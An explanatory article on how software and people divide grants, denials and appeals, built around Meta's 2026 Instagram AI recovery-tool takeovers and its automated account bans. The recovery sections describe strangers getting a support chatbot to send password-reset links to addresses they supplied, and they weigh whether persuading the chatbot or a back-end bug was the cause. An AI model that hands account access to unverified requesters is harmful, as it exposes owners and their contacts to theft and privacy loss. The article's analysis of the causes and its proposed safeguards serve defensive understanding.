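# Asymmetric automation in granting access and deciding appeals

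## What it means to automate a grant, a denial or an appeal

Organisations use software to decide who gets a loan, a travel permit, access to an account or payment for medical treatment. People still check some of these decisions, but which ones varies by organisation. Asymmetric automation is a descriptive label, with no legal standing, for any design in which the amount of human checking depends on which way the decision goes, or on whether it is a first decision or an appeal. A benefits office has such a design if its software may approve a claim but only an official may refuse one. So does a bank whose software decides every application while its staff hear the complaints.

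In two cases in 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put the human check in neither of those places. In the spring, an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of Instagram sent password reset links to email addresses unconnected to the account, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. A stranger who requested a link could take over the account unless its owner had turned on a second login check. In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, and CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reported that she could reach only chatbots. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), citing CBC News, reports that within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that it had closed the case and that she could not appeal again. The speed suggests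 but does not prove that nobody looked at her case. Meta (2026) had announced in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. The company did not directly answer reporters' questions about Ault.

### The terms

A *grant* gives someone what they ask for, as when a bank approves a loan or an office door unlocks for a key card. A *denial* refuses, removes or suspends something, so a ban counts as a denial even if the banned person had asked for nothing. A *false grant* goes to someone who was not entitled to it, such as a thief who opens the office door with a stolen card. A *false denial* refuses or takes away something the person was entitled to. The White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights cites the case of a patient who went without pain medication because the hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's.

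"Entitled" here means entitled under the rules in force. If a platform correctly applies a bad rule, the resulting ban is not a false denial.

An *appeal* is a request by the affected person to have a decision changed, made to the same organisation or to an outside body. A columnist in The Irish Times described an ordinary one in 2025. Google had blocked the columnist's Gmail account for sending spam, which the columnist had not sent. The notice attributed the decision to automatic processing and included a text box for an appeal. The columnist appealed several times, received a rejection without reasons each time, and gave up. The columnist later emailed Google's press office about the episode for an article, and had the account back by the end of the day.

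*Human review* means that a person examines the case and has the information, time and authority to change the result. Contact with a person is not enough. The patient with the dog's records reached her doctors, but they were afraid to override the software. A call-centre agent who can only read the decision aloud does not provide human review either. British data protection law draws a similar line. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft guide from the UK regulator, defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. A *solely automated decision* is therefore one in which no person had real influence on the result, however many people handled the file. The White House also says that the organisation should carry the reviewer's new decision through all parts of the system and undo the consequences of the old one. Otherwise, one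 part of the software may go on enforcing a ban that a reviewer has lifted.

*Reversibility* is how fully and quickly someone can undo an error once it is noticed, and how much effort or money that takes. When a card reader fails, a building manager can open the door, and the person waiting loses a few minutes. The Instagram takeovers were harder to classify. Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the problem, and it could return control of an account by forcing a new password. But the intruders could also read private messages, and a new password could not undo that exposure.

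Canada's federal government takes reversibility into account in its rules for automated decisions by its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, ranging from effects that are "reversible and brief" to effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which covers reversibility and duration alongside matters such as rights, health and economic interests. The level applies to the system as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish between granting a permit and refusing one, even though one mistake can be much easier for an official to correct than the other.

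### Four ways to divide the work

The designs below differ in who decides at each of three points. They are simplified, and a real organisation may use one for small matters and another for large ones.

| Design | Grant | Denial | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machine | Software | Software | Software |
| Machine grants, human denies | Software | A person | Usually a person |
| Machine decides, human hears appeals | Software | Software | A person |
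| Machine grants, machine rejects appeals | Software | Software or a person | Software can reject; a reversal may need a person |

Two organisations could both promise human involvement and offer quite different things. Under "machine grants, human denies", the software approves an application if it finds the conditions met and otherwise passes it to an official, who may still approve it without the applicant having to complain. Under "machine decides, human hears appeals", the software's refusal stands until someone objects, so human review reaches only applicants who learn of the refusal, think it worth fighting and manage to file an appeal.

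The last design differs from full automation only if software can reject an appeal but cannot uphold one. A person whose appeal is rejected may see no difference. The Gmail case looks like an example, because the reversal came through the press office after rejections through the form. CP24 noted that Meta likewise restored some banned accounts after The New York Times brought them to its attention. Both cases fit this design, but outsiders cannot confirm it because they cannot see who or what handled the earlier appeals.

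### When a grant shuts someone out

The usual argument for letting software approve but not refuse is that an approval hurts nobody. The White House took roughly this position on sensitive areas such as health and criminal justice. It accepted that automated systems might provide "positive outcomes" directly, but wanted a person to consider adverse or high-risk decisions first.

That reasoning works fairly well when the only parties are the applicant and whoever pays. If an insurer's software approves a scan that the policy does not cover, the insurer loses some money. The reasoning fails for anything that only one person can control at a time. When the recovery tool let an intruder reset a password, the owner's own password stopped working, so wrongly granting access to the intruder also wrongly denied it to the owner, though no one at Meta had decided to refuse the owner anything. 404 Media's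 *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people who had lost accounts to thieves said they had no way to take the problem to a human.

Someone who loses an account to hackers can then be denied access by the platform as well. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). She had to appeal regardless of how the hackers got in.

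A permissive decision can therefore cause harm. The same difficulty arises when a phone company moves a number to a new SIM card, or when a benefits office agrees to pay into a different bank account. In each case the request may come from the rightful holder or an impostor, and the organisation hears from only one of them. Stricter checks that stop impostors will sometimes stop rightful holders too, because an owner who has lost access to an old email address can look very much like a thief who never had it.

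### Why organisations automate each point

Automated grants are attractive because human support is often slow. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes another security blog that calls Instagram's human support notoriously poor and says some locked accounts take weeks to recover. Meta says its support assistant typically answers in under five seconds. Cost is another reason. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts* describes the assistant as a way to spend less on human customer service.

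Users can gain from this too. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) credits AI with helping people recover hacked accounts, and reports that the success rate rose by more than 30% in relative terms in the United States and Canada that year. A relative rise is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since 30% could mean going from 10 successes per hundred attempts to 13, or from 60 to 78. Still, each additional success restores access to an owner who would otherwise have stayed locked out, and a ban on automated grants would leave some of those owners waiting in the queue.

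Companies automate denials mainly because of volume and fraud. Meta says that in early tests its newer systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no existing review team had found. It also says they work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its previous coverage was about 80 languages. In one of its examples, the software flagged an attempted account takeover after a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a human reviewer might have considered harmless on its own. The automated denial protected the owner by stopping what would have amounted to a false grant. Meta supplied the figures and chose the examples, but the point about scale is hard to dispute. Even the locked-out Gmail user in The Irish Times conceded that a company with so many customers has no other practical way to detect breaches of its policies.

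Organisations also receive many appeals, which take little effort to file. Spammers and scammers can appeal as easily as people with a real grievance, so an organisation that sends every appeal to a person may spend much of that person's day on bad-faith ones. Fraud also gives the organisation a reason to explain little. The columnist accepted that explaining more about how Google's detection works would make it easier to evade. But withholding details also affects honest users, who have to argue against an accusation they have not seen.

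### Who notices the mistake

A person whom an organisation has wrongly refused usually knows about the refusal, because a login fails or a letter arrives, but often doesn't know the reason for it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that 25 platforms had filed in a European Union database of moderation decisions. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, with Brandes checking its grades. The database entries may also be less detailed than the notices users received, though in its notice to Ault, Meta said only that her Facebook account did not follow its rules.

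The victim of a false grant may find out late, or from someone else. Account takeovers through the Instagram tool began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered them on 31 May, according to the filing that Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* describes. An owner who tried to log in during those six weeks would have noticed something wrong, but one who seldom used the account might have learned of it only from Meta's warning. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta called its count of affected users an upper bound because some of the resets may have been true grants, requested by the real owners.

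The organisation often sees the reverse of what the individual sees, because it learns how a case turns out only if it decides one way. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) gives the example of a lender, who discovers whether a borrower repays only by making the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalises the sequence. The decision-maker observes a person's characteristics *X*, computes a score *f*(*X*), and accepts the person if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. It then sees the outcome *Y*, such as repayment, only for the people it accepted.

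Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, and that everyone who would repay is entitled to one. The lender accepts 800, of whom 40 default. Of the 200 it refuses, 60 would have repaid. The lender has made 100 mistakes but can count only the 40 false grants. If it raises its approval threshold, defaults will probably fall, and it will see that improvement. It will also refuse more people who would have repaid, but its records won't show which refusals were mistakes.

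The posts or messages behind a ban already exist when the software acts, whereas a refused loan never produces the repayment record that would show whether the refusal was right. If the platform keeps those posts or messages, it can have people re-examine a random sample of bans and estimate how many were false, including those against users who never appealed. Appeals provide some of the same information without extra sampling, but only if a person or system reviews the case afresh. Software that rejects an appeal using the same data and test as the original ban will mostly repeat the original decision, and the platform may then count a mistaken ban as confirmed.

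## Instagram's AI account recovery tool, April to May 2026

The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 grew out of Meta's effort to make lost accounts easier to recover.

### From launch to shutdown

In December 2025, Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook and announced simpler identity checks for people who had lost their accounts. It said its systems had become better at recognising the devices and places a person normally used, and that owners could also verify their identity with a selfie video. In March 2026, Meta released the assistant on both Facebook and Instagram. The assistant could make changes to an account as well as provide the information found in a conventional help centre. Meta listed password resets among its tasks, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Help for people who could not log in started with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

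Locked-out users have given no evidence that they own the account, so the support system has to establish ownership before it does anything else. This makes them harder to help than users who want a new password while logged in, since being logged in is some evidence of ownership.

Strangers exploited a tool that Meta, in its letter to Nebraska, calls High Touch Support. Press reports generally treat it as the assistant announced in March, though the letter does not name that assistant. Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times report that draws on internal Meta documents, mentions an experiment called "IG Forgot Password Chat". The three are probably overlapping parts of one system, but the filings do not establish whether they are.

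Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, but hackers may have known about the weakness earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had discussed it since March. They may have discussed it for weeks before anyone used it, or Meta's records may miss the earliest cases.

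The takeovers became obvious on the last weekend of May, when instructions spread on Telegram and pro-Iranian posts appeared on the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Similar posts appeared on the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that the White House account was hacked but disputed that the hacker used the recovery tool, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

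Meta discovered the takeovers on 31 May and switched the tool off the same day. It also put every potentially affected account behind a security checkpoint, which required anyone trying to use the account to prove their identity again. It notified Maine and Nebraska on 5 June. Its letter to users is dated 12 June, and the Maine entry gives 19 June as the day of notification. Meta began sending security warnings and reset emails in early June, but an owner who lost an account on the first day could have waited nine weeks for an explanation.

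### The missing check

Anyone who opens a password reset link can choose a new password, so the safety of the procedure depends on where the system sends the link. Services usually send it to an address already on file, assuming that only the owner reads that mailbox. Instagram's system used an address supplied by the person making the request and did not check that it belonged to the account.

The exchange could still have looked like an identity check. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, quotes a news report on a video in which the chatbot sends a code to the new email address and asks the requester to repeat it. A correct answer proves that the requester can read mail at the address they just gave, but not that they own the Instagram account.

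Engadget also reports that the chatbot seemed to rely on the account holder's physical location. Location can slightly strengthen other evidence of ownership, but it is weak on its own because neighbours and relatives may share the owner's location, and a distant stranger can fake it.

### A coding bug or a persuadable chatbot

Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the software that handled the request. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause. If that is right, the repair is fairly small, and the chatbot could return to the same job afterward. Meta promised to compare the supplied address with the account's existing details before any reset, and to look for similar faults in the recovery systems of its other platforms.

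Others described a chatbot that hackers had talked into handing over accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, in Zack Whittaker's newsletter this week in security, took this view but also printed Meta's explanation. Schneier, a security technologist, went furthest. He expected Meta to block this tactic, but argued that there are many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. On that view, Meta should stop letting a chatbot handle recovery at all, rather than just repair one check.

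The available evidence supports Meta's account of the cause. The requests in the published videos were plain, with little sign of elaborate persuasion, and an ordinary web form with the same check missing would have sent the same links. In *1st June 2026*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the episode hardly counted as prompt injection, which means feeding a language model text that makes it depart from its developer's instructions. He blamed the decision to connect a support bot to a process that allowed a takeover in one step. Meta made that decision too, which weakens the defence that the tool worked as intended.

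Both explanations suggest at least one common fix, a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the language model. A separate program could compare the two addresses and refuse to send a link if they differ, so an attacker who persuaded the chatbot would still receive no link. A reader commenting on Schneier's article proposed a similar rule that the reset system send links only to addresses the owner had securely set earlier. The reader added that the model should have no direct access to the secret tokens that make the links work.

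Schneier's objection still applies to owners who no longer have their old mailbox. A strict comparison rejects them, so someone or something else has to decide whether a selfie video or a familiar phone is enough proof. If a chatbot decides, an impostor can try to persuade it. A human agent may also fail. The Next Web asserts that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity, but the same article mentions thieves who bribed telecom insiders to move victims' phone numbers. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can manipulate human support staff into giving access, as they can a chatbot. A human agent would have helped only if required to make the comparison the software skipped.

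### 20,225 people or 34,000 accounts

The Maine filing gives a total of 20,225 people, of whom 30 lived in Maine. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that Meta reached this total by counting users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no second login check, and whose account an intruder had probably entered. Whittaker's newsletter gives the figure as "at least" 20,225, but Meta's total is an upper bound.

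The larger number, roughly 34,000, comes from documents that Isaac and Tan saw and counts all the accounts the attack affected. They report that hackers breached 20,000 of those, which matches the Maine total after rounding. The two figures measure different things, so one is not a correction of the other. Isaac and Tan do not say what happened on the other 14,000 accounts. On many of them, a stranger probably triggered a reset but could not get past a second login check.

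Isaac and Tan add that hackers took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Renaming an account requires access to it, so these accounts are presumably among the 20,000. They also suggest a minimum for the number of hostile takeovers, since few owners would have renamed their own accounts in a way that Meta's staff mistook for theft. The total is then between about 3,500 and 20,225.

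### Two-factor authentication and the first fix

Early reports differed on whether the hackers got past two-factor authentication, a second login check. Meta said it kept intruders out. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the hackers had bypassed it entirely. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method had failed against accounts that used it, even though they had reason to exaggerate their success.

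A password reset leaves the second login check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, in place. A stranger could therefore change the password of a protected account and still be unable to enter it. An owner who found the password changed might reasonably conclude that the protection had failed. Engadget corrected its article along these lines on 10 June.

Most of the evidence suggests that two-factor authentication stopped this attack. However, Jane Manchun Wong, known for examining the code of popular apps, reported losing control of a secondary account despite having two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed*. That takeover may have had another cause, but it is a reason to be careful about saying that the protection worked every time.

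Reports also conflict on whether Meta fixed the problem immediately. Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed it. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels told TechCrunch that the method still worked. Wong said that the takeover and a password change on a second account both happened after Meta's announcement. Hackers claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that other software could still reach the recovery system, but Android Authority could not confirm this.

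Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Meta was forcing password resets and asking owners security questions that week, which could look like a new attack, and a username on sale on Tuesday might have been stolen on Saturday. The company's own documents give 31 May as the last day of the breach. They also show that its announcement on 1 June overstated what it had done. In its letter of 5 June, Meta wrote that it "will" repair the address check before relaunching the tool. Only Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), the letter to users dated a week later, describes the bug as fixed. According to these documents, Meta had only shut the tool down by 1 June. That would have stopped new takeovers if the shutdown was complete, but outsiders have no independent evidence that it was.

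### What Meta could and could not undo

Meta advised owners who regained their accounts through the checkpoint to check their settings for altered email addresses and phone numbers. It also warned that an intruder might have reached a linked Facebook or Threads account.

The loss of privacy was permanent, though its extent is unclear. Meta told regulators that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had seen, but they could have seen birth dates, contact details and direct messages. Everyone who had written to the owner of a compromised account also lost some privacy, even if their own accounts were safe. According to the Maine entry, Meta did not offer victims identity theft protection.

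The theft of a username may be only partly reversible. Collectors prize short names from Instagram's early years, and thieves resold some of them on Telegram within minutes. Krebs on Security reports the hackers' claim that one batch was worth more than half a million dollars. Meta controls which account holds which name, so it could in principle take one back from a buyer, but neither its letter to Nebraska nor its notice to users mentions doing so. Even if it did, the thief might keep the money, and followers might already have trusted whoever was using the name.

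### Cheap safeguards

Comparing the addresses was the simplest protection available, and it failed. Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, argued in TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen using AI support* (2026) that an AI tool able to reset passwords needs the same access controls as any other system with such powers. Huntress sells security services, but two-factor authentication is good evidence for his point. It was a fixed rule at login, outside the conversation, and for owners who had switched it on, it generally kept intruders out even after the recovery tool had wrongly issued a link.

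A message to the old address would have given other owners a chance to object. In December, Meta had announced better text and email alerts about risky activity, but it doesn't say in its filings whether owners received one when a stranger asked for a reset. An alert would have been of limited use without a waiting period, because a takeover could be over in minutes. If the system had held the request for a day or two after warning the owner, an owner who saw the message could have cancelled it. The delay would also have kept genuine owners out for longer, which is a real problem for someone who runs a business through Instagram. And it would have done little for a dormant account with an abandoned mailbox, which the system could have protected only by refusing the reset.

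Meta could also have looked for the error afterwards by checking each day whether reset links had gone to the addresses on file. There should have been no mismatches, so even a handful would have been a reason to stop the tool. This check would not have protected the first victims, but it might have protected most of the later ones. The takeovers continued for six weeks, while Meta was advertising its software's ability to detect them.

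### Regulators, courts and Meta's plans

*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) reports that by 10 June several law firms had announced that they were investigating possible class actions. Such announcements often serve to find clients and are not lawsuits. In January 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed an earlier proposed class action against Meta by Facebook users whose accounts hackers had misused, because the users had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) notes that the judge let them amend their complaint. Instagram users who sued for breach of contract would also have to identify a broken promise.

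In March 2024, long before the recovery tool existed, 41 attorneys general, including Nebraska's, urged Meta to protect users better from account takeovers, according to *A bipartisan coalition of 41 attorneys general call on Meta to protect*, a statement from the National Association of Attorneys General.

The breach did not change Meta's direction much. According to internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan, the company decided to pause the Instagram password experiment and leave every other product running. After the incident, Meta's *Customer support* page still advertised password resets and help with regaining access. In August the company made an AI assistant the main source of support for outside software developers, as Lieberman (2026) announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*.

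## Meta's account bans and automated appeals

Meta disables an account for one very serious violation or for a series of lesser ones. The fullest public description of its procedures is in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. The Board questioned Meta about matters that the company's help pages only partly explain.

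### One violation or many strikes

Meta can ban an account for a single violation it considers egregious, such as a post containing child sexual exploitation material, a serious threat of violence or certain drug offences. The Board calls this approach "one and done". Meta told the Board that it judges such cases individually, using factors such as the user's behaviour and recent activity. When someone reports an account, Meta looks at its name, profile picture, strike history and a limited number of recent posts.

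For lesser violations, Meta removes the post, tells the user which policy it broke and may add a strike to the account. A first strike usually leads only to a warning. Further strikes lead to restrictions, and Meta disables the account when it reaches a set number of strikes. Severe strikes have a separate limit. Strikes expire after a year.

Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasing periods, but Instagram only stops them from broadcasting live. Accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer cannot broadcast live anyway, so many Instagram users face no real penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. The Board also found that Meta's pages contradict each other. According to one, a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another it takes ten.

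People banned after several strikes have usually been warned, but someone banned for one egregious violation may not have been, so the appeal is their first chance to explain that the software misread a family video or that someone who broke into the account made the post. In June 2025, Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, shared a video of herself and her daughter, and Meta permanently disabled her business account. Meta refused the appeal she filed minutes later, according to SmarterArticles, citing ABC News. Meta apologised and restored the account after ABC News contacted the company.

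### What happens in an appeal

In the cases that journalists have documented, Meta's notice of a ban usually cites a broad rule without identifying the post that broke it, and it may include a button for requesting a review. If the user requests one, software or a member of staff reviews the case. Meta then restores the account or confirms the ban, and its confirmation can be final.

Some users told the Board that they could not appeal at all, or could not download their content. Others opened a new account to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that promises round-the-clock support by email or chat. Some of them lost the new account too, because Meta bars banned users from opening another. The Board's charter does not let it hear users' complaints about bans, so it can't help them directly. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Michael McConnell,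 a Board member, wrote that users often find the appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

### More AI and fewer reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give more advanced AI a larger part in enforcing its rules over the next few years. It would introduce each system only after it consistently outperformed existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a plan to give AI more power over both bans and appeals. In the announcement, Meta was more cautious about appeals. Its support assistant would explain why the company had removed something, show the options for appeal and track progress, but people would keep their "key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. That wording still allows software to reject some appeals before any person sees them.

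*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some violation categories by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. It also reports that human reviewers had usually handled users' appeals, which is consistent with what Meta said in March.

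Meanwhile, Meta was losing many of the people who could do that work. On 20 May it laid off roughly 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its workforce, according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the cuts reached the integrity teams, which deal with abuse on the platforms. Constantin adds that those laid off included people who had judged accounts and appeals. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of layoffs planned for November.

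That November, employees told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" were running content moderation and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the employees also said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. The employees were anonymous and some may have feared for their jobs, but they could see the process from the inside.

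### Hanson, Rodney and Ault

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had marked their accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

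The rejection may have been automated, as news reports say, but they offer no direct evidence, and a week is long enough for a person to have looked at the case. The Hansons recovered their account after The New York Times raised it with Meta for an article published on 21 July. Meta then apologised and told Hanson that the activity on her account did comply with the fraud rules, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the article. Nothing suggests that the account had changed in the meantime, so whoever or whatever handled the appeal probably had enough evidence to decide it correctly.

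In 2025 Meta banned all six accounts that Athenia Rodney used personally and for work, including JuneteenthNY's, over alleged child exploitation material. The notice attributed both the finding and the ban to Meta's technology. Rodney searched JuneteenthNY's photo archive for anything that could have caused the ban and found nothing. She lives in Atlanta, and she then remembered that Meta had warned her shortly before the ban about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore.

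She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and a state consumer protection office, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of these efforts worked, according to press reports, which do not record how quickly Meta rejected her appeal. Meanwhile, JuneteenthNY had to convince sponsors that it was a real organisation with a 17-year history, because they could find only an account with about 500 followers.

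Meta restored the JuneteenthNY account after The New York Times asked about it, but maintained that the ban had been correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. The initial ban was reasonable. Closing an account protects other people when an intruder is posting material that breaks those rules, and Meta cannot wait for the owner to notice. But the owner had done nothing wrong, and refusing to return the account after she had proved her identity was a false denial. A reviewer who checks only whether an account broke a rule will always uphold this kind of ban. The reviewer also has to find out who was using the account, and Meta's own login warning was a strong clue.

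Jasmine Ault in Toronto also suspects hackers. She found suspicious login attempts from shortly before Meta closed her three accounts on 24 September 2026, and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta has not confirmed her theory or publicly named the rule she supposedly broke, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was a false denial.

Meta closed Ault's appeal within minutes, though she spent about 26 hours trying to get a review. She then paid US$14.99 for a month of Meta Verified, expecting to reach a person. According to SmarterArticles, citing CBC News, another chatbot closed her ticket and told her she had "reached her limit of support interactions". She had still not recovered the accounts when TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’* covered her case on 1 October.

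The New York Times raised five banned accounts with Meta, including Hanson's and Rodney's. Meta concluded that hackers were behind two of the bans, that two others were its own mistakes and that the fifth was justified. Journalists look for striking cases, so these results are weak evidence of how often Meta makes mistakes. But they show that another review could change the outcome after the ordinary appeal had failed.

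A successful appeal may not prevent another ban. Meta restored the account of Roberto Suarez, an influencer with more than 500,000 followers, and suspended it again a few weeks later for alleged copyright violations. Meta reversed the second ban soon after The New York Times asked about it.

### The Oversight Board's decision of 4 June 2026

The Oversight Board's first decision on an account ban upheld the ban. In 2025 Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The account had not quite reached the strike limit, so Meta based the ban mainly on the threats. The Board agreed that the threats justified a permanent ban, and that Meta had been right to remove three other posts. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains that the company referred the case itself because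 it found safety, free expression and dignity difficult to balance.

The Board was more critical of how Meta reached the right result. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board pointed out that a victim without such connections would have had no recourse. Its criticism therefore covers accounts Meta wrongly leaves up as well as those it wrongly takes down.

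The Board also objected that Meta has no intermediate penalty for egregious violations. It suggested a long but temporary suspension when there are mitigating factors, and a read-only period of fixed length for ordinary violations on Instagram. These penalties would make Meta's mistakes easier to undo, since the owner would keep the account and its contents while contesting the decision.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many commenters said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others had lost their accounts after strangers took them over, and some reported that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment. The comments cannot establish how common wrongful bans are, but they suggest that the cases in the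 press were not isolated.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It issued guiding principles for the industry instead, and expects to make recommendations in later cases about accounts. Under the principles, users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and should still have access to the company's justification for the ban. Companies should prioritize human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation leads to a ban. The Board accepted that AI could make reviews more accurate and thorough, but it objected to companies running an appeal through the same automated process and "expecting different results with the same inputs".

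Prioritizing edge cases for human review protects users less than a right to human review, because the edge cases still have to be identified. If software identifies them by their low confidence scores, a mistake with a high score will never reach a person.

Google's practice shows that written reasons are not enough on their own. The Irish Times columnist locked out of Gmail could write an appeal in a text box, but regained the account only through the press office. YouTube, which Google owns, has long published a strike policy similar to Meta's. Three strikes within 90 days end a channel, and a single case of severe abuse can too.

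Meta welcomed the decision and promised to publish initial responses to the Board's "recommendations", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The Board had made no formal recommendations. Meta had promised in January to implement the decision, but doing so did not require it to change its appeals process, because the Board upheld the ban and issued only principles.

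### Meta's claim of fewer mistakes

Meta's main defence is that its new AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and found 10% more violations. In a November statement to The Guardian, which Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta described these figures as averages from its "latest tests" of enforcement against content that breaks its rules. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June.

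If the tests were sound, the new software is an improvement on human review. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and wrongly remove 100. On one reading of Meta's figures, the software would correctly remove 1,100 and wrongly remove 87. Users would see less harmful material and lose fewer legitimate posts. Automation also spares people from looking at violent and sexual material all day, which can traumatise them.

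These figures are hard to interpret, however. Meta's statement omits its staff's error rate and does not separate wrongful removals from missed violations. An average could also hide poor results in particular languages or on serious accusations such as child exploitation. The tests covered content, whereas a decision to close an account can depend on its whole history and on who was using it.

Roberts also said that Meta's older AI tools had made all five bans that The New York Times raised. If so, those bans are not evidence against the new tools. But Meta's 13% figure compares the new tools with people, so it doesn't show that the new tools are better than the software that banned Hanson. Roberts's explanation also covers only the original bans, not Meta's rejection of Hanson's appeal a week later.

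Meta's two percentages leave out the error rate on appeals, which may be very different from the rate on first decisions. Suppose software bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. All 50 of those owners appeal, along with 150 whose bans were correct. If the same software rejects every appeal, it will be right in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%, but none of the wrongly banned owners will get their accounts back. The share of wrongly banned owners who do get their accounts back would be a useful figure. To estimate it, Meta would need people to re-examine a sample of rejected appeals.

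Meta's regular reports instead measure wrongful removals as a share of all content. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts them at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That could still be a large number, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The percentage is low partly because most posts break no rule and Meta never tries to remove them.

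An earlier estimate, which counted mistakes as a share of enforcement actions, was much higher. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two out of every ten actions in the previous month might have been mistakes, according to SmarterArticles. Meta later reported that it had roughly halved enforcement mistakes in the United States by early 2025. But in late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

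The highlights of Meta's report for early 2026 include the 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres that the company took down in 2025, but no figures for wrongful bans or appeals. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each route, broken down by region and language. It does not ask for the number of successful appeals, so a platform could publish everything the Board asks for without revealing whether its appeals work.

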